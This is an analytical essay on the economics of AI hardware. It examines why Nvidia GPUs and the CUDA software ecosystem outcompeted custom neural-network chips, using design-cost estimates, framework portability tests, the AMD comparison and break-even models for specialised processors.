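### The two-for-two rule and DaDianNao

To decide whether a custom chip is worth designing, Khazraee and colleagues use what they call the two-for-two rule. It concerns the total cost of ownership, which is the cost of buying, housing and powering hardware over its life. A company at least breaks even if two conditions hold:

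1. The total cost of doing the work on existing hardware is more than twice the design cost of the new chip.
2. The new chip at least halves the total cost per operation.

If a company would spend $20 million on GPUs, a custom chip that costs $10 million to design and halves the cost of the work would only break even, at $10 million for the design and $10 million for the work. The company saves money if its GPU bill is larger or the chip cuts the cost of the work by more than half. Khazraee and colleagues give the example of a video service that spends $30 million a year on converting videos and could design a chip for $10 million. If the chip halved the running cost, the service would pay $25 million in the first year and $15 million in each later year.

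They apply the rule to DaDianNao, a neural accelerator that Yunji Chen and colleagues had described in 2014. DaDianNao keeps its weights in memory on the chip, and its designers proposed linking 64 chips so that the system could hold large networks. Khazraee and colleagues put the design cost at $4.3 million for a 28 nm version that combines four of the original chips on each piece of silicon. Their rates and working times imply roughly this breakdown:

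| Item | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | One full set | $2.25 million |
| Licences | Links between chips, clock circuit and basic building blocks | $0.77 million |
| Logic design | 30 person-months of labour, plus software | $0.58 million |
| Layout | About 15 person-months of labour, plus software | $0.51 million |
| Server | Circuit board and 9 person-months of programming | $0.18 million |
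| Package | Design and tooling | $0.11 million |

The items add up to $4.4 million, slightly more than the published total. Nvidia spent about that much on research every day in fiscal 2017.

The study compares a server full of these chips with Nvidia's K20X, a data-centre GPU. The server does 470 trillion operations per second, costs $6,200 to build and draws about 3.5 kilowatts. The K20X does 0.26 trillion, costs $3,300 and draws 225 watts. Over the life of the hardware, each trillion operations per second costs $17,580 on the GPU, nearly 400 times the $44.30 it costs on the custom chip.

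An older process would be cheaper still for most buyers. A 40 nm version of the chip costs $3.3 million to design, and its total cost per operation is about 175 times lower than the GPU's. A company that would otherwise spend $100 million on K20X GPUs could design this version and do the same work for less than $4 million. The 28 nm version is cheaper overall only when the GPU bill exceeds $326 million.

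If these figures are right, design cost can't be why GPUs won. A company meets the first condition of the two-for-two rule if it spends only $8.6 million on GPUs. Owning one K20X costs about $4,600 over its life, so any company that needed 1,900 of them should have designed its own chip. Several internet companies were large enough to need that many. Khazraee and colleagues still call design cost the main obstacle to custom chips in data centres, which is reasonable for less common tasks but hard to reconcile with their own figures for DaDianNao.

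### Testing the estimate

The GPU in this comparison is slow, at 0.26 trillion operations per second. Coates and colleagues got about 0.8 trillion from a GTX 680, a gaming card of the same generation as the K20X, and one K80 GPU has a peak of 2.8 trillion. The study's figure may be realistic for the small batches of a service that has to answer quickly, but it is too low for training.

Correcting the K20X's speed makes little difference to the conclusion. At 0.8 trillion operations per second, the K20X would cost about 130 times as much per operation as DaDianNao, and at 2.8 trillion it would cost 37 times as much. A chip that is 400 times cheaper to use saves 99.7 per cent of the running cost and one that is 37 times cheaper saves 97 per cent, so either would easily meet the second condition.

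There is more doubt about whether a real chip would have performed so well, because Khazraee and colleagues had no working servers to measure and took DaDianNao's properties from its published description. They also modelled only inference, so the result is weak evidence about training.

The design cost is the least convincing part. The estimate includes six person-months, or about $95,000, for the software that connects the chips to a company's existing cloud service. That might be enough for a company running a few fixed networks on its own machines, but it is far too little for a chip that outside researchers would use to train networks of their own design. Fifty programmers working for three years would cost about $28 million at the study's rates, more than six times its estimate for the whole project.

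The estimate also includes the cost of only one set of masks. If the first chips had a fault that required a completely new set, the design cost would rise by half. The labour figures for DaDianNao are also estimates based on its description and the researchers' experience with other accelerators. For the Bitcoin chip, however, the researchers measured how long their own logic design took.

Other estimates for a custom processor in these years are much higher, from $30 million to $80 million, probably because they describe different projects. Khazraee and colleagues estimate the least a company could spend on a simple, repetitive chip for its own use. A product for outside customers needs more testing, software and support. The higher range therefore applies more to a company that wanted to take customers from Nvidia, and the lower figure to one that wanted to replace GPUs in its own data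 centres for a single task.

### How much design cost explains

How much design cost matters depends on the size of the market as well as on the estimate. The next table applies the first condition of the two-for-two rule to three design costs, then compares the GPU purchases a single company would need with Nvidia's total data-centre revenue. The purchase price is about 72 per cent of the cost of owning a K20X, so a total GPU bill of $60 million includes about $43 million of hardware.

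| Design cost | GPU bill needed | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, fiscal 2016 | Share in fiscal 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.3 million | $8.6 million | 2% | Under 1% |
| $30 million | $60 million | 13% | 5% |
| $80 million | $160 million | 34% | 14% |

These shares are a rough measure of spending on neural networks. Data-centre revenue includes GPUs for graphics and scientific computing, but it leaves out the gaming cards that many researchers used for training.

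Designing a chip cost $30 million to $80 million, so a company in 2015 would have had to be one of Nvidia's largest data-centre customers before its own chip made financial sense. A year later the market was almost two and a half times as large, and more companies could have justified the expense. Design cost therefore explains the shortage of rival chips well up to about 2015, but less well from 2016 onwards.

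Design cost is a poor explanation for the choices of the largest companies. Google could afford to design its own inference chip, yet it kept buying GPUs for training, so it must have had other reasons for not replacing them.

Design cost also does not explain why chips that already existed had so few users. DARPA helped pay for TrueNorth, and research grants paid for much of the work on SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. Their makers did not have to recover the design cost from buyers, so they could have supplied the chips for little more than the production cost. But few researchers would have given up GPUs for hardware that could not train the networks they wanted, even if it were free.

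A start-up was in the hardest position. A tenth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2016 would have brought it $34 million a year, or about $19 million after production costs at Nvidia's average margin. At that rate, recovering a $30 million design cost would have taken 19 months, and an $80 million one more than four years, even if the start-up spent nothing on salaries or a successor chip. To win that business, it would have had to persuade customers to move programs they had already written for Nvidia's GPUs.

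## CUDA and the software built on it

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 as a platform for writing general-purpose programs for its GPUs. By 2015, most popular tools for training neural networks relied on it for speed. A rival chip with better arithmetic still needed its own software, and researchers had little reason to write it for a chip that few of them owned.

### Drawing a neural network

In the early 2000s, GPUs accepted only instructions for drawing pictures, so a programmer who wanted to run a neural network on one had to write the network's calculations as drawing instructions. The program stored the inputs and weights as textures, the images that games wrap around objects, and had the GPU draw a rectangle with one pixel for each neuron. A shader, the small program that works out a pixel's colour, multiplied the inputs by the weights and added up the results, and the resulting colour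 was the neuron's output.

*Neural Network processing on the GPU*, from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, gives code of this kind for a network that judges positions on a checkerboard. Each pixel has four values, normally for red, green, blue and transparency, so one pixel holds a neuron's output for four positions. The last line of the shader halves each output and adds 0.5, presumably because the outputs run from −1 to 1 and colour values must lie between 0 and 1. Running the code again on the finished picture computes the next layer.

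A shader could write only to its own pixel and could not exchange results with its neighbours, so many calculations needed several rounds of drawing. In their 2005 paper *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard nevertheless reported training a two-layer network more than three times as fast on a GPU as on a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4. They wrote that machine learning on dedicated hardware "typically ends up in disaster" because of cost, obsolescence and poor software, whereas every PC already had a GPU.

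Before he went to Nvidia and worked on CUDA, Ian Buck had tried to make GPUs easier to program. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) describes a few additions to C for applying one operation to many pieces of data, and a compiler that hid much of the graphics hardware from the programmer.

### Kernels, blocks and shared memory

With CUDA, programmers could write C and forget about pixels. Nickolls, Buck and colleagues (2008), in *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA*, explain that the programmer writes a kernel, a function that describes the work of a single thread, and then chooses how many blocks of threads will run it. Their example multiplies one list of numbers by a constant and adds it to another list. Training does the same thing when it corrects a layer's weights:

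```
kernel correct_weights(n, step, correction, weight):
    i = block_number * 256 + thread_number    # the weight this thread handles
    if i < n:                                 # spare threads do nothing
        weight[i] = weight[i] - step * correction[i]

copy the weights and corrections to the GPU
blocks = n / 256, rounded up                  # enough threads for every weight
run correct_weights with that many blocks of 256 threads
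```

In the earlier training example, the weights were 2, 0 and 1, the corrections were 1, 2 and 3, and the step size was 0.05. Thread 0 changes the 2 to 1.95, thread 1 changes the 0 to −0.10 and thread 2 changes the 1 to 0.85, all at the same time. An ordinary C program would put nearly the same line of arithmetic in a loop and make the changes one after another.

The largest layer mentioned in the digit network of Cireşan and colleagues has 5,002,000 weights, which need 19,540 blocks. CUDA requires the blocks to be independent, so the GPU can run them in any order and start a new one whenever there is room. Nvidia's GPUs of 2008 could run 768 to 12,288 threads at once, or 3 to 48 of these blocks. The same program worked on all of them, so a laboratory that bought a larger GPU did not have to rewrite it.

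Threads in the same block can also cooperate, which shaders could not do. After copying part of each matrix into shared memory, the threads wait at a barrier, which no thread may pass until every thread in the block has reached it. Each thread can then safely use numbers that the others copied.

CUDA had its own restrictions. A kernel could not call itself or start new threads, and the program had to copy data between CPU and GPU memory. These restrictions mattered little for neural networks, whose arithmetic follows a fixed order.

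Writing a fast kernel remained hard even after writing a correct one became fairly easy. *GPUs Reshape Computing* (Greengard, 2016) quotes Kurt Keutzer of the University of California, Berkeley, who said that programming GPUs for high efficiency was "still very difficult" and that companies kept much of the expertise to themselves. Very few people knew both neural networks and GPU programming well, so most researchers depended on kernels that others had written.

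### Putting CUDA on gaming cards

Nvidia supported CUDA on its GeForce gaming cards, including the cheap ones, rather than limiting it to expensive cards for scientists. This meant adding circuits that most buyers would never use.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, from March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive says that CUDA raised the company's costs by 50 per cent when its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 35 per cent. On those figures, the cost of making a product that sold for $100 rose from $65 to $97.50, which left $2.50 for everything else. Gamers would not pay extra for CUDA. Huang recalls that Nvidia's stock-market value fell from $6–8 billion to about $1.5 billion.

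Huang recalled these figures almost two decades later, and they are probably overstated. Nvidia's annual gross margin stayed above 30 per cent in the years after CUDA's release, so costs cannot have risen by half across the whole company. The 2008 financial crisis also pulled down share prices. Huang's account is still good evidence that Nvidia knowingly gave up profit to give CUDA to people who had not asked for it.

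The benefit came from students and researchers who already owned a gaming card or could afford one. The four experiments that established GPUs for training neural networks all used GeForce cards. Thompson and Spanuth note that virtually every computer had a GPU before CUDA, but only the most sophisticated programmers used GPUs for anything except graphics. Their chart, based on Nvidia's own catalogues, shows the number of CUDA applications growing from 2012 to 2017.

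A games market alone was not enough to make a parallel chip succeed. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell chip, which Sony used in the PlayStation 3. Like a GPU, it had many arithmetic units working in parallel. Cell had the sales volume that most designers of neural-network chips lacked, but it had no software comparable to CUDA. Thompson and Spanuth report that its makers discontinued the line three years after the console came out, partly because the chip was so hard to program.

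### From a kernel to a framework

By the middle of the decade, few researchers wrote CUDA kernels for their networks. Most used a framework, a program that builds a network from ready-made layers and automatically calculates how to adjust the weights. The framework called Nvidia's libraries, which ran the kernels.

| Software | What it provided | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA | A way to write and run kernels | Nvidia |
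| cuBLAS | Fast matrix arithmetic | Nvidia |
| cuDNN | Convolutions and other neural-network operations | Nvidia |
| Caffe | Networks described in a plain text file | University of California, Berkeley |
| Theano | Networks described as mathematical formulas in Python | University of Montreal |
| Torch | Networks built from modules in the language Lua | Researchers at several institutions |
| TensorFlow | Networks described as graphs of operations | Google |

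Such tools saved researchers a great deal of work, as LeCun (2019) describes in *Deep Learning Hardware*. In 1987 he and Léon Bottou started writing a neural-network simulator, along with their own programming language to control it. The public could not use the code until 2002, when few people still cared about neural networks. The frameworks of the 2010s were free from the start and included the many small engineering tricks that make a network train well, so other groups could reproduce a result quickly. AlexNet's developers released their GPU code, and within two years almost everyone in computer vision was using convolutional networks.

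LeCun attributes the success of GPUs in deep learning to their wide availability, generality, programmability and "well-supported software stacks". He had worked on neural-network chips at Bell Labs before joining Facebook, a large buyer of GPUs. But these reasons involve hardware and sales as well as software, and he does not try to separate their effects.

### What cuDNN added

Nvidia released cuDNN in 2014. Until then, every framework had its own kernels for convolution, and its developers had to retune them for each new generation of GPU.

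Convolution was difficult to program well. A common method copies the patch of image under each filter position into a column of a large matrix, then multiplies that matrix by the filters. In AlexNet's first layer, a patch has 363 numbers and each image has 3,025 patches, so a batch of 128 images produces a matrix of about 141 million numbers. The matrix takes up 562 megabytes, while the images take up less than 80 megabytes, because the patches overlap and most pixels are copied several times.

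*cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) avoids storing this matrix. It works out which pixels belong in the small square of the matrix the GPU is about to multiply, loads only those into on-chip memory and discards them afterwards. This takes some extra arithmetic but no extra space in the GPU's main memory.

"cuDNN: Efficient Primitives for Deep Learning" tested five typical convolutional layers on Nvidia's K40 GPU with various batch sizes. cuDNN was 1.0 to 1.41 times as fast as Caffe's own code. It was 0.8 to 2.25 times as fast as cuda-convnet2, a later program by AlexNet's first author, so the older approach of writing special kernels for particular cases was still sometimes faster. cuda-convnet2 slowed down sharply with batches of 64 or fewer, while cuDNN kept 86 per cent of its top speed with a batch of 16.

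In a full training test, cuDNN made Caffe 36 per cent faster, cutting the time for 200 rounds of training from about 290 seconds to 213. The paper labels the underlying figures as seconds, but they must be milliseconds, because otherwise each round would have taken 24 minutes. The paper gives no figure for the memory that Caffe saved. At the Chinese company Baidu, where one of the paper's authors worked, the saving made room for larger networks and batches.

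To get these gains, users only had to change one setting when they installed Caffe, and their existing network descriptions worked as before. cuDNN also ran the five layers 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast on Nvidia's new GTX 980 as on the K40, although the GTX 980's peak speed was only 15 per cent higher.

cuDNN cannot explain why researchers first chose GPUs, since it came out two years after AlexNet, and 36 per cent is small beside the GPU's lead over a CPU. It matters more for what happened next. A rival chip now had to beat GPUs running code that Nvidia's own engineers had tuned, and that code improved every year without any effort from users.

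### The network effect, premise by premise

A product has a network effect if each new user makes it more valuable to the others. Applied to CUDA, the argument runs as follows:

1. Programmers prefer to write for hardware that many people already own.
2. The libraries they write attract more users to that hardware.
3. A new chip needs a compiler and libraries before it has customers to pay for them.
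4. Customers also have to pay for moving their existing programs.
5. A new chip can therefore fail even if its hardware is better.

Huang defends the claim about programmers' preferences on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He says the number of chips people already have "defines an architecture" and everything else is secondary. His example is x86, the design behind Intel's CPUs, which outlasted several more elegant rivals because so much software needed it. Huang is explaining his own success, and he goes too far, because people who owned gaming cards had no reason to train neural networks on them until the cards were much faster than CPUs.

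The spread of convolutional networks after AlexNet is good evidence that libraries attract users, but weaker evidence that libraries attract users to a particular chip, because researchers also wanted the networks' accuracy.

A start-up's most serious problem was that it had to supply software before it had customers. Chetlur and colleagues stress that writing fast kernels requires detailed knowledge of the chip and careful control of where data goes. A start-up had to hire some of the few people who could do this, then keep up with several frameworks that changed every few months. Makers of spiking chips also needed a training method, which a version of cuDNN for their chip would not have provided.

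### The price of moving a program

Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting a program for a specialised chip costs $11 per line. They assume that a programmer earns $75,000 a year, costs the employer another 30 per cent, works 1,780 hours and writes five lines an hour:

$$\frac{75{,}000 \times 1.3}{1{,}780 \times 5} \approx \$11\ \text{per line}$$

Rewriting a 100,000-line program would cost about $1.1 million. The true cost is probably higher, because Thompson and Spanuth treat five lines an hour as the upper limit on how fast a programmer can rewrite code, and they expect programmers with the right skills to be scarcer.

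Rewriting 100,000 lines of code for a new chip would cost a customer about $1.1 million, which is small next to the $30 million to $80 million cost of designing the chip. But the chip's maker pays the design cost once, while every customer with a program to move has to pay to rewrite it. Thirty customers with 100,000 lines each would spend $33 million between them. Before 2012, the cost of rewriting programs had discouraged researchers from switching from CPUs to GPUs. After they switched, it discouraged them from leaving GPUs for other chips.

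A framework should make it easier to move programs to a different chip, because its developers can do the work for all its users. In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh and colleagues measured how well this works. They picked more than 60 functions from each of three frameworks: TensorFlow, PyTorch (the successor to Torch) and JAX (a newer framework from Google). Some functions were popular and others were chosen at random. They ran each function's tests on an Nvidia T4 GPU and on the third version of Google's TPU.

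| Framework | Functions that failed at least one test on the GPU | Functions that failed at least one test on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Popular functions were no less likely to fail. Of the 20 PyTorch functions that appear most often in public code, 46 per cent failed on the TPU and none failed on the GPU. Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81 per cent were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Sorting a list took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU.

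Moving an ordinary neural network is probably easier than these results suggest. Some PyTorch functions failed because the TPU replaced 64-bit numbers, which training seldom needs, with less precise ones. TensorFlow failed 22 per cent of the time even on the GPU, where people had been training networks with it for years. Mince and colleagues also point out that their tests are much shorter than training, so delays such as compiling a function for the TPU take up a much larger share of the time in the tests. Convolution, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in an image network, took only 1.5 times as long on the TPU.

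A network needs all its functions to work. Xu and colleagues note that an unsupported operation can force a specialised chip to send work back to its host computer, which wastes time and energy on moving data. Even one such operation can therefore cancel the gains from those the chip runs quickly.

### Changing the chip beneath the framework

A serious objection to the idea that CUDA locked its users in is that whoever controls a framework can replace the chip it runs on, and users may hardly notice. A neural network is a short program. In Caffe, it is a text file that lists the layers and contains no reference to CUDA. Caffe users could switch to cuDNN, for example, by changing one setting, and the framework used its old code for anything that cuDNN did not support.

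*Retriever* (2026), a paper on robot software, compares this arrangement to the Unix operating system. Unix spread to many kinds of computer because its developers had rewritten it in C, so moving it required a new C compiler and only small changes to the rest. Similarly, a framework turns a network into a graph of operations, and a compiler translates the graph for each chip.

JAX is the best evidence for the objection. Its designers planned from the start to use XLA, a Google compiler that produces code for both GPUs and TPUs. Almost all the JAX functions that Mince and colleagues tested worked on both chips, and 92 per cent ran faster on the TPU. PyTorch's developers added support for XLA later, through a separate library, and the failure rate of 44 per cent reflects that. Portability therefore depends much more on whether someone has paid for a good compiler than on anything permanent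 about CUDA.

The objection is strongest for a company that controls its framework, networks and data centres, as Google did, so it could run TensorFlow on its own TPUs. A start-up controlled none of these and had to persuade outside framework developers to support a chip that hardly anyone owned.

It is also weaker for research than for finished products. Researchers kept inventing operations that no library included, and on a GPU they could write a CUDA kernel for a new one the same afternoon. LeCun argues that research needs flexible, programmable chips with extensive libraries, and that price and power consumption matter less. He wants 32-bit arithmetic for experiments so that researchers can rule out low precision as the cause of a failure. For inference on servers, he puts cost and power ahead of flexibility. CUDA's software was most useful to the people training new networks, who were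 also the least interested in saving energy.

### Why AMD did not share the success

Comparing Nvidia with AMD is the fairest way to test how much software mattered, because their hardware was similar. AMD has been Nvidia's main rival in graphics since it bought ATI in 2006. Its GPUs suit matrix arithmetic for the same reasons as Nvidia's, and they also use external memory and sell to gamers. In 2012, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made both companies' best gaming chips on the same 28 nm process.

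| | AMD Radeon HD 7970 | Nvidia GTX 680 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $549 | $499 |
| Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 264 | 192 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 3 | 2 |

AMD's card was ahead on every measure except price. Coates and colleagues still chose the GTX 680 for their billion-weight networks, and very few researchers trained on AMD's cards.

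AMD, like Nvidia, built on Buck's work at Stanford, using it as the basis for Brook+, its first convenient programming system. It then put its effort into OpenCL, an open standard for writing programs that could run on chips from many companies. OpenCL offered an alternative to depending on Nvidia, but its programs did not necessarily run fast on every chip. The best way to divide a matrix into blocks depends on the size of each chip's memories, so a fast OpenCL library needed a separately tuned version for every design. Volunteers adapted Caffe and Torch to OpenCL, but AMD did not release MIOpen, its counterpart to cuDNN, until 2017.

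Money was part of the reason. AMD lost $660 million in 2015. It spent $947 million on research and development that year, split between CPUs and GPUs, while Nvidia spent $1.33 billion, mostly on GPUs and their software. The two companies' games sales were also less similar than they seem, because Nvidia dominated the market for separate graphics chips. AMD's games sales included chips for the PlayStation 4 and Xbox One, but students could not install Caffe on those consoles.

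AMD's failure to win over researchers shows that suitable arithmetic, cheap external memory and a games market were not enough. Nvidia had all three, along with an early, well-funded software platform. That platform was the clearest difference between the two companies in 2012, when AMD's hardware was fully competitive, but AMD's failure does not prove that software alone decided the outcome.

### CUDA's hold in 2025 and 2026

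Huang still regards software as Nvidia's main protection against competitors. In a 2026 interview introduced by The Transcript Desk in *Jensen Huang*, he attributes CUDA's strength to programmability and the depth of the ecosystem around it. Nvidia's enormous data-centre revenue is consistent with that, but revenue is a poor measure of CUDA's contribution because buyers also pay for Nvidia's chips, networking equipment and ability to deliver them in large numbers.

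Fewer people now need to write CUDA directly. OpenAI released Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, in 2021. The programmer writes Python-like code that operates on whole blocks of data, and the compiler arranges the threads and shared memory. Triton works on AMD's GPUs as well as Nvidia's. PyTorch, which has replaced Caffe, Theano and Torch in most research, has been able to generate Triton kernels automatically since 2023.

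PyTorch also runs on AMD's GPUs, where many programs need no changes. AMD's version even accepts commands that contain the word "cuda". PyTorch's support for TPUs has been weaker, as Mince and colleagues found in their tests. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working with Meta to improve it.

The largest customers can use chips other than Nvidia's. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to install AMD GPUs that will draw 6 gigawatts, and Anthropic runs its Claude models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as on Nvidia's GPUs. Companies of this size can hire experts to write kernels, and they run a few model designs on huge numbers of chips. If moving to a different chip costs $50 million in programming and saves 10 per cent of a $10 billion hardware bill, the company gains $950 million. A university group with eight GPUs and a new idea every week would save very little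 by switching and might lose months. Researchers and smaller companies therefore still depend heavily on CUDA, but the few buyers who account for a large share of spending depend on it much less.

AI systems that write kernels could weaken CUDA's advantage further. In February 2025, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than a fifth of the tasks in KernelBench, a new test from Stanford researchers. But three months later, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, had made one of the main matrix kernels for training its Gemini models 23 per cent faster. That kernel ran on TPUs, so AI could already improve code for a chip with far fewer human programmers than CUDA has. Models have become much better at programming since then.

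Cheap, automatic rewriting would undermine the claim that customers must pay heavily to move their programs, and it would let a start-up produce libraries with a much smaller staff. But Nvidia can use the same tools to improve its own libraries, and models have far more CUDA code to learn from than code for any newer chip. Somebody also has to check the code these tools produce. A slightly inaccurate kernel can spoil a training run for weeks before anyone notices, whereas a mistake in a sorting routine is usually obvious. Users have had more than a decade to find such faults in Nvidia's libraries.

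## Custom chips overtaken while they were being built

A custom chip takes a year or more to design, and nobody can change its circuits once it is made. General-purpose chips keep improving in the meantime, so the custom chip has to repay its cost before they catch up and before researchers abandon the kind of network it was designed to run.

In 2005 Steinkraus and colleagues expected GPUs to avoid the obsolescence that had ruined dedicated hardware, because manufacturers regularly released faster models that still ran the old code. The latest upgrade had doubled the speed of the group's program.

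### The break-even rule

Thompson and Spanuth used a formula to model a buyer who can spend the same money on one specialised chip or on a series of general ones, each faster than the last. The specialised chip is faster than the first general chip but never improves, and the buyer picks whichever option does more work in total.

Let *P*<sub>s</sub> be the speed of the specialised chip and *P*<sub>u</sub> the speed of a general chip today. If general chips improve by a fraction *λ* each year, their speed after *t* years is *P*<sub>u</sub>e<sup>*rt*</sup>, where *r* = ln(1 + *λ*). The two options do equal work over *T* years when

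$$P_s\,T=\int_0^T P_u\,e^{rt}\,dt=P_u\,\frac{e^{rT}-1}{r}$$

Dividing both sides by *P*<sub>u</sub>*T* gives the speedup at which the specialised chip breaks even:

$$\frac{P_s}{P_u}=\frac{e^{rT}-1}{rT}$$

*T* is the time for which the price of one specialised chip would keep the buyer supplied with general chips. It depends on four quantities: *m*, the years a buyer keeps each general chip; *k*, the cost of producing one chip of either kind; *F*, the design cost of the specialised chip; and *N*, the number of specialised chips made. A general chip costs about 2*k*, because Intel's fixed costs per chip roughly equal its production costs. A specialised chip costs *k* + *F*/*N*. If both makers add the same percentage of profit, it cancels out:

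$$T=m\cdot\frac{k+F/N}{2k}=\frac{m}{2}\left(1+\frac{F}{kN}\right)$$

Thompson and Spanuth set *m* at 4 years and *F* at $30 million. They estimate *k* at $50 by dividing Intel's 2015 production costs, about $20 billion, by the roughly 400 million processors it sold.

Suppose a company makes 27,000 specialised chips. Each costs $1,161, including $1,111 for design, which would buy 11.6 general chips at $100 each. Used one after another for four years each, the general chips would last 46 years. If general chips improve by 8 per cent a year, *r* is 0.077 and *rT* is 3.57, so by the formula a specialised chip must be 9.7 times as fast as a general one to break even.

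The improvement rates come from quality-adjusted US government price statistics for processors. Speed per dollar rose by 48 per cent a year in 2000–04, 29 per cent in 2004–08 and 8 per cent in 2008–13. The table's third column gives the volumes that Thompson and Spanuth calculated, and the last column gives the result if the specialised chip lasts only four years.

| Yearly improvement | Speedup | Chips needed | *T* in years | Chips needed with a four-year life |
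|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 2× | 1,000,000 | 3.2 | 921,000 |
| 48% | 10× | 167,000 | 9.2 | 83,000 |
| 48% | 100× | 83,000 | 16 | 7,400 |
| 8% | 2× | 81,000 | 17 | 248,000 |
| 8% | 10× | 27,000 | 46 | 37,000 |
| 8% | 100× | 15,000 | 82 | 3,500 |

### Giving the chip a realistic life

Nobody keeps a processor for 46 years. Intel's first microprocessor was about a year old 46 years before Thompson and Spanuth published their paper. The formula produces such long lives because it assumes that the buyer uses one general chip at a time and saves the rest of the money for later.

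A data centre would instead run several general chips side by side. Suppose the specialised chip lasts *L* years, and its price would otherwise go on general chips over the same period. The break-even speedup becomes

$$\frac{P_s}{P_u}=\frac{T}{L}\cdot\frac{e^{rL}-1}{rL}$$

When *L* and *m* are both four years, *T*/*L* is the price of the specialised chip divided by the price of a general one. The other factor, the allowance for progress, is 1.17 at 8 per cent a year and 2.42 at 48 per cent.

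When progress is slow, assuming a realistic chip life makes a specialised chip with a small speedup harder to justify, because the buyer has less time to recover its high price. At 8 per cent progress, the volume needed to justify a twofold speedup triples. When progress is fast, the same assumption can favour the specialised chip. At 48 per cent, the volume needed to justify a tenfold speedup halves, because a buyer of the rival chips can no longer save money for much better ones nine years away.

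Thompson and Spanuth found that slower progress in general-purpose chips cut the volume needed for a tenfold speedup to about a sixth. With a four-year life, the volume falls by only a little more than half, so their main conclusion still holds, but less strongly.

The 8 per cent figure is also doubtful, and Thompson and Spanuth acknowledge a debate about how to calculate it. On a standard speed test, processors improved by 22 per cent a year after 2005. Using 22 per cent in their original formula raises the break-even volume for a custom chip with a tenfold speedup from 27,000 chips to about 74,000.

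A more serious limitation is that these calculations compare specialised chips with CPUs. Thompson and Spanuth count GPUs as specialised chips, so the volumes they calculate help explain why buyers moved away from CPUs, but not how many neural accelerators a company had to make to compete with GPUs.

### The same race against GPUs

GPUs cost more than the average CPU and improved faster than CPUs did after 2008. A new calculation needs these assumptions:

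- The competing GPU costs $500, about the launch price of a GTX 680.
- A custom card costs $300 to produce, including its memory and board, and $30 million to design. Its maker takes no profit.
- Buyers use both kinds of card for four years.
- Software costs nothing.

GPU progress is harder to reduce to one number. Between 2012 and 2017, Nvidia's best gaming cards went from 3.1 trillion operations per second for $499 to 11.3 trillion for $699, so speed per dollar rose about 21 per cent a year. Nvidia's Titan V, a $2,999 card released in December 2017, could do 110 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. With that card as the endpoint, the rate is about 36 per cent. The peak speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every year between 2012 and 2017 if we count the change to 16-bit numbers as progress and ignore the higher prices. The table gives the number of custom cards needed at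 each rate.

| Speed advantage over the GPU | GPUs improve 21% a year | 36% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× when the chip goes on sale | 82,000 | 144,000 | Never pays |
| 5× when the chip goes on sale | 22,000 | 31,000 | 185,000 |
| 10× when the chip goes on sale | 9,900 | 13,400 | 48,000 |
| 10× when design starts, two years before sale | 15,000 | 28,000 | Never pays |

The last row accounts for the time it takes to design the chip, which Thompson and Spanuth's formula leaves out. A tenfold lead shrinks to 6.8-fold in two years if GPUs improve by 21 per cent a year, and to 2.5-fold if they double annually. At the fastest rate, the custom card would be too expensive even if its design cost nothing. Two years is a reasonable estimate for a new company, though Google took only 15 months to develop its first TPU.

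Each card in that example does the work of nearly seven GPUs when it goes on sale, so 15,000 of them would replace about 100,000 gaming cards, worth some $51 million. Few buyers needed that much computing for neural networks in the mid-2010s.

Cheap gaming cards made it much harder for custom chips to compete. If the competing GPU were a data-centre card at $3,300, the price of a K20X, the volumes in the last row would fall to about 2,000 and 3,400 at the two lower rates, and 24,000 cards would be enough even at the highest rate. A company whose only alternative was a data-centre GPU therefore had far more reason to design its own chip than a maker hoping to sell to university laboratories.

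### Neural chips of the 1990s

An earlier generation of neural-network chips competed with CPUs that were improving by about 52 per cent a year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage disappears in five and a half years.

| Chip | Maker | Weights on the chip | Precision of weights | Connections per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETANN (1989) | Intel | 10,240 | Analogue | 2 billion |
| Net32k (1991) | Bell Labs | 32,768 | −1, 0 or 1 | 320 billion |
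| ANNA (1991) | Bell Labs | 4,096 | 6 bits | 4 billion |
| CNAPS-1064 (1991) | Adaptive Solutions | 262,144 | 8 bits | 1.6 billion |
| Ni1000 (1990s) | Intel | 262,144 in its main layer | 5 to 8 bits | 10 billion |

A connection here means one multiplication and one addition. The chips differ too much in precision for their speeds to be directly comparable. Net32k was the fastest partly because multiplying by −1, 0 or 1 takes hardly any circuitry.

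LeCun, who worked in the group that made Net32k and ANNA, says both chips ran convolutional networks using shift registers, circuits that pass data along a row. These let the chips slide a filter across an image without repeatedly fetching the same pixels from external memory. ANNA stored its weights as charges on capacitors and refreshed them from a separate memory because the charge leaked. It ran a digit-reading network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, which LeCun says was about 500 times as fast as the best workstations.

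That speed amounts to 130 million connections a second, only about 3 per cent of ANNA's peak. The 500-fold figure may overstate the chip's advantage. LeCun gives 10 million operations per second for a typical workstation of the mid-1990s. At that rate, an efficient program would have run the network in 26 milliseconds. Workstations were slower when ANNA appeared, so the chip's advantage over efficient software was perhaps between 26-fold and a few hundredfold.

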